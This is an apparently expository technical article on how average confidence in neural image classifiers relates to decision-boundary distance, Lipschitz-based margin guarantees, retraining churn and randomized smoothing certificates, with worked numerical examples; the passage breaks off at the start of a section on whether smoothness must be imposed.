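# Confident Average Predictions and Decision-Boundary Stability in Neural Classifiers

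## Classifier scores, decision boundaries and what is averaged

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes and assigns a probability to each class. People usually read the probability of the chosen class as the network's confidence. A network with high average confidence may still change its answer when someone alters the input by an amount too small to see, or retrains the network. How well average confidence indicates stability depends on which average one takes, and on whether stability means keeping the same answer after small input changes or after retraining.

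Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 95.25% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They moved 100 correctly labelled images in the worst direction they could find. Accuracy fell to 51.43% at a distance of 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.1, spread evenly, shifts each number by about 0.002, less than half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

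Networks of this family are also extremely confident. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top-class probability above 0.99999 for a close relative of that network on the same photographs. The two findings can't be combined, because they come from different networks and a median gives little information about the images on which a network is less confident. An older experiment measured both quantities in one network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that small changes to CIFAR-10 images produced an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. That average was taken over the altered images, so it shows that the network was confident after its predictions had changed.

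Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term for a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the network to give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and also found that a change made to fool one network could fool another trained on different images.

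### From an input to a class

For an input x, a network with K classes computes K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, one per class. These are its scores (the literature also calls them logits). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest score, and the probability of that class is the confidence. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.94. With two classes, a single score g(x) is enough. Its sign gives the class, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−|g(x)|)).

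When a network is very confident, large differences in score barely change its softmax probabilities. For example, a two-class score of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and a score of 12 gives 0.999994. This is one reason theoretical work tends to average scores rather than probabilities.

Suppose an input consists of only two numbers, so that every possible input is a point on a map, and let the score be the height of the ground at that point. Land above sea level belongs to one class and everything below it to the other. The shoreline is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for every pair of classes. Confidence depends on height above or below sea level, and stability depends on distance to the shore. On a gentle slope,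 both increase as you move away from the shore, but a cliff top can be high above the sea and still close to the shore, so a prediction there is confident but unstable.

Paiton and colleagues took flat slices through the input space of real images, which has thousands of dimensions, and centred each slice on a test image. The slices preserve distances that a projection onto a plane would distort. The researchers also looked for further directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, along which the boundary lies close to the image, and found 50 for each of the 100 images. Even along the tenth, a step of 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.48%, so the boundary is close to these images in several directions.

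### Margins, slopes and churn in one small example

This example applies the two-class score g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, whose boundary is a straight line, to three inputs. The last column gives their scores after an imagined retraining that moved the line slightly, to 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 8 = 0.

| Input | Score | Confidence | Score margin | Input margin | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
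| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | −5 | 0.993 | 5 | 1.0 | −8 |

The *input margin* is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a straight boundary, the margin equals the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The weights here are (3, 4), with length 5, so the first input has a margin of 5/5 = 1. *Class stability*, written S(f), is the input margin averaged over the data distribution. For these three inputs, it is 0.8, but this average does not show that the second input lies only 0.4 from the line.

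The *score margin* is the size of the score, |g(x)|. With many classes, it is the gap between the two largest scores, so scores of 4, 1 and 0 have a score margin of 3. The average score margin over the data is the *co-stability*, S*(g), which in our example is (5 + 2 + 5)/3 = 4. The *Lipschitz constant*, L(g), is the largest rate at which the score can change per unit of change in the input. Here the slope is 5 everywhere, so L(g) is 5 and a step of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.5. Dividing the co-stability by the Lipschitz constant gives the *normalised co-stability*, 4/5 = 0.8. This equals the class stability here because the slope is constant, but in general it is only a lower bound on the class stability. The averaged quantities come from *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026).

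*Churn* is the share of inputs on which two training runs of the same recipe predict different classes. Retraining changed the predicted class for only the second of the three inputs, so the churn is one in three.

Von Berg and colleagues divide the co-stability by the Lipschitz constant because rescaling a score changes its co-stability without changing any prediction. Doubling g raises the mean confidence over the three inputs from 0.956 to 0.994, the co-stability from 4 to 8 and the Lipschitz constant from 5 to 10. The decision boundary, the class stability and the normalised co-stability do not change.

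The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all inputs, but it can also be defined over a small ball around a single input, as Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) do in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They prove that this local constant can exceed any chosen value even when the score margin at the point is arbitrarily large and the training loss there is arbitrarily small. High confidence at one point therefore doesn't limit how steeply the scores change around it. The theorem doesn't show that the decision boundary is nearby, because a large local constant can also come from a margin that rises steeply.

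### Why the classifier itself has no Lipschitz constant

Unlike the score, the class that a classifier outputs jumps at the decision boundary. If the two classes are labelled −1 and 1, and two inputs on either side of the boundary are 0.001 apart, the output changes by 2 over a distance of 0.001, a rate of 2,000. The rate grows without limit as the inputs get closer together. In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) state as a proposition that no classifier that outputs more than one class on a connected domain has a finite Lipschitz constant.

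A common workaround is to assume an empty gap between the classes. Liu and Hansen object that the constant then depends on the width of the gap, which one would expect to shrink as more data are added. The constant also depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label the classes. With a gap of 0.2, the labels 0 and 1 give a constant of 5, while the labels 0 and 1,000 give 5,000 for the same task.

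Liu and Hansen's deeper objection is that an infinite Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between very different classifiers. They compare two on the interval from −1 to 1. One is a step that changes class once, at zero. The other uses the step's label at every rational number and the opposite label at every irrational one, so every interval contains both classes. Neither has a finite Lipschitz constant, but class stability is 1 for the step and 0 for the other classifier. Liu and Hansen integrate the distance over the interval, whereas von Berg and colleagues average it, so the step's 1 becomes 0.5 as an average over evenly spread inputs.

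The measure does not depend on whether the labels are right. Moving the step from zero to −0.5 raises Liu and Hansen's figure from 1 to 1.25, whatever the true classes are, because more of the interval then lies far from the jump. The measure does depend on whether very thin sets of exceptions count. Liu and Hansen offer a second version that ignores exceptions of zero total length, and under it the minefield scores as high as the plain step. For that version, they prove that some network can match a target classifier on all but a tiny share of inputs with almost no loss of stability, but they leave open how to find such a network.

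### Three averages and three kinds of stability

Mean confidence usually means the probability that a trained network assigns to its predicted class, averaged over many test images. One can instead average over many copies of a single image, each with different random noise added, or keep the image fixed and average over networks trained the same way from different random starting points.

A classifier's average score over noisy copies of an image can stay high even when the decision boundary is very close. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise typically puts only about one fifty-fifth of its length into any direction fixed beforehand, whereas an attacker can put the full length into the worst direction. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) uses the same fact to argue that if label-flipping changes filled much of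 the space around an image, a few random samples would find one. Even if 50 of the 3,072 directions led to a different label, random noise would be unlikely to find such a change. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the consequence when they trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise added to every pixel. Their attack still produced an error rate of 90.4%, at an average confidence of 97.8%.

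Averaging confidence over training runs can hide disagreement between them. Suppose three runs classify the same image, two as "cat" and one as "dog", and each assigns 0.99 probability to its own answer and 0.01 to the other animal. The runs' average confidence in their own answers is 0.99, just as it would be if they all agreed. The average probability of "cat" is 0.66, which does reflect the disagreement.

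Stability of the boundary also has three meanings. Stability under input perturbation concerns how a fixed network responds when the input changes. Stability during training concerns a fixed input, which the boundary may cross repeatedly as the weights change. Stability across retraining concerns how two finished networks compare. Accuracy is a poor guide to stability across retraining because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two models with similar accuracy may have differently shaped boundaries. Two runs that each get 95% of 10,000 images right could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 1,000. Average distance to the boundary is also a poor guide. Paiton and colleagues found that their measurements on MNIST varied little across random seeds, but two boundaries can be equally far from the data on average and still put a given image in different classes.

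The main comparison is between mean confidence over test inputs and stability under input perturbation. Confidence averaged over noisy copies of a single input relates to the same kind of stability, but only for that input. Confidence averaged over training runs relates to stability across retraining. Boundary movement during training is also relevant because training can keep raising confidence after the network has fitted its labels, whether or not the boundary has stopped moving.

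### Measuring the distance to the boundary

An attack that changes the predicted class gives an upper bound on the input margin, because the boundary is no farther from the original input than the altered input is. Von Berg and colleagues estimate class stability by attacking each input at increasing radii, recording the first radius at which the class changes, and averaging these radii. A stronger attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius, so the estimate tends to be too high, and a weak attack makes a network look more stable than it is.

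A certificate is a radius within which the predicted class provably cannot change, so it is a lower bound on the input margin. If an attack succeeds at 0.30 and a certificate covers 0.05, the input margin lies between the two. Computing the margin exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of known exact methods can grow so fast with network size that they are impractical for large networks. One kind of certificate divides the score margin by the Lipschitz constant. That constant is also NP-hard to compute, so the certificate uses an upper bound on it, which keeps the certificate valid but shrinks the radius.

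Distances are also comparable only if they are measured the same way. Paiton and colleagues use Euclidean length, while Goodfellow and colleagues limit the change to each pixel separately. Their limit on MNIST was 0.25 per pixel, and a change of that size in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7, so the limit is not comparable to a distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes. The small network's average confidence over test inputs was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than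 its accuracy.

Overconfidence and instability are different faults, and the usual remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, does not reduce instability. It divides all the scores of a trained network by one positive constant. This raises or lowers every confidence but doesn't change the order of the scores, so every predicted class stays the same. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) chooses the constant so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats average confidence as one important aspect of calibration and uses the same scaling to remove differences in it before comparing models. This scaling could bring the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence over test inputs to 95.25%, equal to its accuracy, but every image that changed class at a distance of 0.1 would still change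 class there.

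## What a confident average implies about the boundary

A high mean confidence over inputs does not limit how close the decision boundary can be to those inputs. A function of one variable is enough to prove this, so the point is not part of the dispute over smoothness. Averages over training runs and over noisy copies of an input do provide guarantees, but of a different kind.

### A confident classifier with a hundred boundary points

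Take a circle of circumference 1, with inputs spread evenly around it, and let x be the distance travelled from a fixed starting point. The score is

g(x) = tanh(K sin(2πkx)), with k = 50 and K = 20.

The sine completes 50 waves around the circle, and K stretches each wave to a height of 20. The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the result is almost a square wave, close to 1 on one short arc and close to −1 on the next. One can read this score as the probability of the first class minus that of the second, so a score of 0.98 means probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

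The sign changes twice in each wave, which gives 2k = 100 boundary points spaced 0.01 apart. An input between two of them is at most 0.005 from the nearer one, and the average distance is a quarter of the gap, so the class stability is 1/(8k) = 0.0025.

Only inputs very close to a boundary point have a score far from ±1. The average of |g| over the circle is below 1 by about 2 ln 2/(πK) = 0.022, so the co-stability is about 0.98 and the mean confidence over inputs is 0.99. The score is steepest where it crosses zero, so its Lipschitz constant is the slope there, 2πkK, or about 6,283.

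The mean confidence and the class stability can be set independently. The formula for the shortfall does not include the number of waves, k, so raising k from 50 to 50,000 leaves the mean confidence at 0.99 but reduces the class stability to 0.0000025. Raising K brings the mean confidence as close to 1 as one likes without moving any boundary point.

### Low confidence and a distant boundary

A linear classifier can show the reverse case, low average confidence with high stability. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from −½ to ½ and the score is 0.08x. The mean confidence over inputs is 0.505, barely above chance. The only boundary point is at zero, and the class stability is 0.25, a hundred times that of the circle classifier.

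Multiplying either score by a positive constant swaps their confidences. For the circle, the table uses 40 sin(100πx), the raw score that gives the same class probabilities as the tanh version.

| Raw score | Mean confidence over inputs | Boundary points | Class stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sin(100πx), on the circle | 0.989 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| The same, divided by 4,000 | 0.502 | 100 | 0.0025 |
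| 0.08x, on the line | 0.505 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same, multiplied by 10,000 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.25 |

The argument holds for any two-class classifier whose score is zero on at most a negligible set of inputs. Every confidence approaches ½ as the constant multiplying the score shrinks towards zero, and approaches 1 as the constant grows. The average changes continuously, so some constant gives any chosen mean confidence between ½ and 1 without changing any predicted class. Scores tend to grow during training, so some of a trained network's confidence may come from scale alone.

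### The margin inequality

To get from confidence to distance, one also needs a limit on the slope. Suppose the classifier assigns different classes to x and x′. Then g(x) and g(x′) lie on opposite sides of zero (or one of them is zero), so they differ by at least |g(x)|. The Lipschitz constant L(g) also limits the difference to L(g) times the distance between the two inputs. Putting these together gives

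distance from x to x′ ≥ |g(x)| / L(g).

This holds for every differently labelled x′, including the nearest, so the input margin is at least |g(x)|/L(g). Averaging both sides over the data gives the inequality that von Berg and colleagues use:

S(f) ≥ S*(g) / L(g).

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) draw the argument as a double cone in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the point (x, g(x)), and the graph of the score must stay between them, so the score can't reach zero before the lower line does.

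For the circle classifier, the inequality guarantees a class stability of at least 0.978/6,283 = 0.00016. The true value is 0.0025, about 16 times larger. This ratio grows in proportion to K. At K = 200, the mean confidence over inputs exceeds 0.998 and the guarantee is about 157 times too small. Raising K makes this classifier more confident and weakens the guarantee, but does not move the boundary.

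How much is lost depends on which score represents the classifier. The next table lists three scores that give the same predictions everywhere on the circle. The third is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest boundary point, positive in one class and negative in the other.

| Score | Co-stability | Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed class stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(20 sin(100πx)) | 0.978 | 6,283 | 0.00016 |
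| 40 sin(100πx) | 25.5 | 12,566 | 0.0020 |
| Signed distance to the boundary | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |

Von Berg and colleagues point out that for the signed distance, the co-stability and its normalised form both equal the class stability. As a raw score, the signed distance would give a mean confidence of only 0.5006 over the circle, but its guarantee is exact. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the guarantees for the other two scores are loose because a guarantee underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the score rises more slowly than its Lipschitz constant permits. The tanh score rises at the full rate only near the boundary points and is almost flat elsewhere, with a slope below one hundred-millionth at half of all inputs.

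One remedy is to bound the slope only near the input x. If L is the largest slope within a radius R of x, the input margin is at least the smaller of |g(x)|/L and R. The cap at R is necessary because L does not bound the slope outside that radius. For example, an input midway between two boundary points of the circle classifier has a true margin of 0.005, but the global constant guarantees only 0.00016. Within a radius of 0.004 of that input, the slope never exceeds about 0.10, so |g(x)|/L is close to 10 and the guaranteed margin is the full 0.004.

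Finding the largest local slope of a real network is hard. Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling slopes at random points near the input and extrapolating to the maximum with extreme value theory, which models the largest values in a sample. The resulting CLEVER score estimates a lower bound without proving it. If the samples miss a short steep stretch, the estimated slope is too small and the radius too large. On the circle, only about 3% of inputs have a slope above half the maximum.

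Global Lipschitz constants are easier to bound, by multiplying the largest stretch each layer can apply to its input. The product is a valid upper bound, but Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. Even a tighter estimate might not give large radii, because ordinary training does not aim to push the boundary away from the data. Designers can instead build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance.

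With more than two classes, the score margin replaces |g(x)|. Weng and colleagues compute a separate Lipschitz constant for the difference between the winning score and each rival, divide each score gap by its own constant, and keep the smallest result. Brau and colleagues use one constant L for all the scores together. With Euclidean distances, they divide the score margin by √2 × L, because one step can lower the winning score while raising a rival's. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0 and L is 5, the guaranteed radius is 3/(5 × 1.414) = 0.42.

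The slope has to match the way one measures distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is the largest length of the score's gradient (its rates of change in each input number), and that the definition of length depends on the type of perturbation. It is the Euclidean length for Euclidean distance, and the sum of the absolute rates for a limit on the change to each input number separately. The straight-line score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has rates of 3 and 4, so the two constants are 5 and 7. At the input (2, 1), where the score is 5, the margin is 1 in Euclidean distance but 5/7 ≈ 0.71 per input number.

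If the score cannot exceed 1 in size, a high average also limits how many inputs can have small scores. In the circle example, |g| falls short of 1 by 0.022 on average. An input with |g| below 0.5 falls short by more than 0.5, so such inputs can make up at most 0.022/0.5, or 4.4%, of the total. All the others have an input margin of at least 0.5/L(g). With L(g) at 6,283, that bound is only 0.00008, so here too the guarantee's practical value depends on the slope.

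A certificate, like class stability, does not depend on whether the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong prediction can have a certificate too.

### A stable boundary whose labels flip

So far the classifier has stayed fixed while the input moved. Von Berg and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the classifier's parameters change instead. The score is w tanh(x), where w is a single adjustable weight between −1 and 1. When w is 0.0005, positive inputs belong to the first class and negative inputs to the second. Changing w to −0.0005 switches the class of every input except zero, although no score changes by more than 0.001.

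Both classifiers have their only boundary point at zero, so each has a class stability of 0.5 for inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. Class stability does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on which side has which label.

Normalised co-stability can't detect it either. The average absolute score over the interval is 0.43|w| and the Lipschitz constant of the score is |w|, so their ratio is 0.43 for every nonzero w. Raw co-stability does detect it. At w = 0.0005, it is about 0.0002, so the scores are very close to changing sign.

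A similar inequality applies to weights. Von Berg and colleagues assume that a change in the weights alters every score by at most J times the size of that change, so an input's label can flip only if the weights move by at least |g(x)|/J. In the example, J is 1. For an input with x = 1, a weight change of 0.001 can flip the label at w = 0.0005 but not at w = 0.5, where the score is 0.38.

A high score margin can therefore protect against small weight changes, even though it does not, on its own, protect against small input changes. This protection again depends on the margin relative to a slope, so multiplying the finished score by 1,000 would not change it, because |g(x)| and J would grow by the same factor. Von Berg and colleagues need this separation to extend their theorems from finite collections of classifiers to networks with continuously adjustable weights. The example doesn't show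 that retraining a real network produces such a flip, because two training runs start from different random weights and usually end with weights much more than 0.001 apart.

### What an average over training runs allows

Suppose many runs of the same recipe classify one fixed image, and the probability they assign to "cat" averages 0.9. Some runs may still predict another class. Let q be the share that do. A run that predicts something else gives "cat" a probability of at most 0.5, since the class it prefers has at least as much. The remaining runs give "cat" at most 1. The average is therefore at most 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − q/2. Setting this to at least 0.9 gives

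q ≤ 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

When the average probability for "cat" is 0.90, up to 20% of the runs may disagree with the majority. Actual disagreement can come close to that limit. If 81 runs out of 100 assign "cat" about 0.9985 and the other 19 assign it 0.48, the average is 0.90 and 19 runs predict something else. If every run assigns exactly 0.9, the average is the same, but all the runs agree.

| Probability of "cat" in 100 runs | Average | Runs predicting another class |
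|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in every run | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 in 90 runs, 0 in 10 runs | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.9985 in 81 runs, 0.48 in 19 runs | 0.90 | 19 |

In the second row, the ten dissenting runs predict another class with certainty. Such runs lower the average more than runs that narrowly disagree, so there can be fewer of them. In general, the share of runs that give "cat" a probability of t or less is at most (1 − 0.9)/(1 − t). For t = 0.01, this is about 10%.

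The bound also limits churn. With two classes, if a share q of the runs assigns an image to the class with the lower average probability, two runs drawn at random disagree on that image with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 0.32 at q = 0.2. If the average probability of each image's more likely class, taken over runs and then over images, is 0.9, the bound limits the average q to 0.2. Expected churn is then at most 0.32, because 2q(1 − q) is concave and variation in q across images can only reduce its average. An average probability of 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.04.

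These bounds apply to the average probability that the runs assign to one fixed class. They don't apply to the runs' average confidence in their own answers, which can be high even when the runs disagree. A single run's confidence of 0.9 doesn't guarantee agreement either, because one run doesn't determine the average. How often real networks disagree has to be measured.

### What an average over noisy copies allows

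An average over a neighbourhood can certify a radius if one changes the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a second classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from any base classifier f. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most frequent class.

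Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns A at every input within a radius of

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

around x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 gives 1.16, and lowering it to 0.6 gives 0.13.

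The proof looks for the worst base classifier compatible with the known share. Move the centre of the noise by some step δ. Among all base classifiers that return A on a share p of the copies around x, which returns A least often around x + δ? It is the one that puts all of its B inputs as far as possible in the direction of the step. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share of A around the new centre is

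Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a step of 0.3 leaves a share of 0.75, and a step of 0.64 leaves one half. Every other base classifier with the same starting share does at least as well, so A keeps its majority up to that distance.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which may be discontinuous and may have a boundary arbitrarily close to x. The radius is the largest that can be certified from p alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond it. When the boundary is straight, the smoothed and base classifiers are identical and the radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the earlier straight-line example, the input (2, 1) lies 1.0 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, that is two standard deviations, so p is Φ(2) = 0.977 and the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

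For other base classifiers, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose a base classifier divides a line into stretches of length 0.0001 and returns A on the first nine tenths of each stretch and B on the last tenth. Around any input, noise with σ = 0.5 covers thousands of stretches, so A receives 90% of the votes and the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere. But every input is within 0.000045 of the base classifier's decision boundary, so an attacker can still change the base classifier's output with a tiny perturbation.

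This is why the result doesn't conflict with the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues on a network trained with noise. They attacked the network itself, and the theorem's guarantee covers only the vote. Smoothing also doesn't make every base classifier useful. In the first example, noise with σ = 0.5 would scatter copies over the entire circle, and each class would receive about half of the votes, so the certified radius would be close to zero even though the classifier's mean confidence over inputs is 0.99.

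The theorem also fits the margin inequality. Cohen and colleagues cite a later, more general result by other researchers that applies to averaged probabilities as well as votes. If h(x) is the probability of class A averaged over noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) is a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. At an average probability of 0.9, the score is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, its slope is at most 2, so its sign cannot change within a distance of 1.28/2 = 0.64 from x. Averaging over the noise provides the slope limit that an ordinary network lacks, without constraining the network's weights.

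Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a cautious lower limit, which kept the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 4σ. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can make this happen more often by moving an input to where the votes are almost tied.

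In high dimensions, noisy images hardly overlap with clean ones, so a network trained only on clean photographs may classify the noisy copies badly, and no class may get a high share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best certified share was 12%, from a classifier that labelled 44% of images correctly.

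### Confidence far from the training data

Mean confidence over test inputs also doesn't show how a network behaves elsewhere in the input space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, make predictions with almost full confidence on inputs far enough away in nearly any direction. These networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score changes linearly with the input.

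Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight path. Each region is convex, so the path can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some α the path stays in a single one. There, the score of class k is α times a fixed number plus a constant. Unless two classes share the same fixed number, the class with the largest one has the highest score once α is large enough. Its lead grows in proportion to α, apart from the constant, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if the gap between two classes grows by 0.01 per unit of α, then ignoring the constant, it reaches 10 at α = 1,000, which gives a confidence of 0.99995.

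The theorem excludes networks in which two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost impossible in normal training. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the scores by a constant only increases the distance at which the network reaches the same confidence.

The decision boundary also gets farther away. In almost every direction, the final region widens in proportion to α, and the distance to any flat boundary inside it grows at the same rate. A ReLU network can therefore be both confident and stable on inputs that look nothing like its training data. The circle classifier failed differently, because its confidence was high but the boundary was close.

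Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. Hein and colleagues prove that far from the data, all the scores approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be multiplied without limit. They still tested the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Random noise images had to be multiplied by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers projected them back into it, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

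They also trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on noise images and on the worst variants found near them. Its test error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, and its mean confidence over test images was 0.948, against 0.949 for the ordinary network, which is too close to tell the two apart. On noise images that the researchers had altered to raise the confidence, mean confidence was 1.000 for the ordinary network and 0.112 for the second.

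Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give a partial reply in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They argue that scaling up an input is the obvious way to move away from the training data in two dimensions but a poor model of unfamiliar images, and they question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. In their account, a deep network filters its input for features that separate the training classes. An unrelated image usually contains few of those features or an odd combination of them, so its last-layer features fall closer to the decision boundary and confidence drops. This boundary lies in the space of last-layer features, where distances need not match distances between images.

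To test the account, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image collections and checked whether confidence separated familiar test images from images in the other four. When a familiar image was randomly paired with an unfamiliar one, the familiar image received the higher confidence about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attributed 7.4 percentage points of the shortfall from perfect separation to unfamiliar images whose last-layer features overlapped with those of familiar ones. They attributed only 4.2 points to the combined effect of overlap between training classes and unfamiliar images falling in regions of excessive confidence.

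Hein and colleagues' measurements on natural images are similar. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave higher confidence to a familiar image than to a photograph of a house number in 85% of pairs. When the familiar image was paired with an altered noise image, it received the higher confidence in only 3.5% of pairs. Pearce and colleagues restrict their claim to unrelated images and state that their results do not cover adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network.

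## Four views on whether smoothness must be imposed

A high average score guarantees a distance to the boundary only if something limits the slope of the score. Designers can impose this limit by building a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value, by adding a penalty for steep scores to the training loss, or by using adversarial training, which perturbs each training input within a small radius to raise the loss as much as possible.

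Researchers disagree about whether smoothness must be imposed. Their arguments fall into four views, though few authors hold any of these in its pure form, and several supply premises for a conclusion they don't draw.

### View 1: ordinary training is enough

1. A network with many more parameters than training examples can fit the same labels in many ways, and some of these give simple boundaries.
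2. Ordinary gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, favours simple boundaries.
3. A simple boundary lies far from the data, on average over inputs.
4. Explicit smoothness constraints are therefore optional.

Most support for the second premise comes from work on generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, switched off two common regularisers, weight penalties and randomly altered training images. The test accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". They suggested that the training method itself acts as a regulariser, but they analysed this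 only for linear models. The review *Deep learning* (2021) likewise describes training algorithms as appearing to favour some of the models that fit the data over others.

These claims are not about the distance to the decision boundary. A network can generalise well and still have a boundary close to almost every test input, as Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) has the strongest wording, calling hard restrictions on what a model can represent "not only unnecessary" but "arguably undesirable". Wilson prefers a flexible model with a mild bias towards simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson is also writing about generalisation,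 but if the argument were applied to decision boundaries, it would count against a fixed cap on the Lipschitz constant and not against a penalty on steep scores, because Wilson includes regularisation among the ways to create a mild bias.

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined the decision boundary more directly. They counted the connected regions in which a network predicts a single class, along lines and planes through training images. Networks trained with larger weight adjustments, or with fewer examples per adjustment, had fewer regions. They used this count because the input margin is too hard to compute, but a low count doesn't guarantee a large margin. For example, a single threshold on a line always makes two regions, but if every input lies within 0.001 of the threshold, class stability is at most 0.001.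 Their theorem covers only a simplified two-layer network.

The bias towards simplicity might also exist before training. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues this for networks with random weights and measures how many bits of a random input must flip to change the predicted class. Training could strengthen or remove that bias.

View 1 most naturally draws on a result about network size from Von Berg and colleagues. They prove, under assumptions about the data, that a classifier that fits noisy labels can be highly stable only if it has many more parameters than training examples. View 1 depends on the converse, that a large, ordinarily trained network will be stable, which they leave open. They also say it is unclear whether gradient descent favours stable classifiers, and they recommend research on training methods that explicitly do so.

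### View 2: stability must be built in or trained for

1. The ordinary training loss depends only on the scores at the training inputs.
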